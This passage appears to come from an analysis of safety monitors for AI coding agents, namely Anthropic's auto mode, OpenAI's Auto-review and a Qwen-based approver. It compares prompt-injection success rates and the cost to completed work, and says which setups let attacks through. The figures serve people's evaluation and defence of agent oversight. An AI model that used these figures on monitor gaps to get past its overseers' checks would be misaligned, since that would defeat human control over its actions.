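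For prompt injection, the benefit of a monitor depends heavily on the agent it guards. The 0.09% success rate without auto mode is Anthropic's average over its latest models. If all three models faced the same 720 attempts, this rate equals about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most about two attacks to prevent. If auto mode had no effect, both successes would fall in the group without it by chance a quarter of the time.

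Attacks succeeded much more often against OpenAI's agent in the same test, and its monitor made a much larger measured difference. They succeeded 137 times in 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 42 times with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. Claude with auto mode had the better final result, but the evidence that the monitor prevented attacks is much stronger for OpenAI's system. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before these results were published. In the browser figures, too, how much a monitor can help depends on the agent. Without auto mode, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, so auto mode could prevent about four times as many attacks on Opus 5.

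Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, compare OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review, with manual approval by counting interruptions rather than measuring harm. In their illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can change. Auto-review checks the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer method in four of those cases and asks the user in three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. It clearly saves users' attention, but its effect on safety compared with manual approval is unclear because the researchers don't report what human approvers would have caught on the same cases.

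Zhu and colleagues found the largest reduction in attack success, from 95.6% to 29.2%, but their approver was a Qwen model, not auto mode or Auto-review. All the attacks came from two tasks, with ten runs per agent in each condition, so they are a narrow sample of what attackers might try. The tasks presented harmful actions as necessary steps in the user's project, which helps explain why nearly all the attacks succeeded without an approver.

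The drop in completed work after adding the approver varied widely around the average. With Google's Gemini CLI, attack success fell from 100% to 3.3%, while completed work fell only from 96.9% to 94.6%. With Alibaba's Qwen Code, attack success fell from 90% to zero, but completed work fell from 94.6% to 50%. The approver model and its review criteria were the same in both cases, so an operator can't assume the drop measured with one agent will apply to another.
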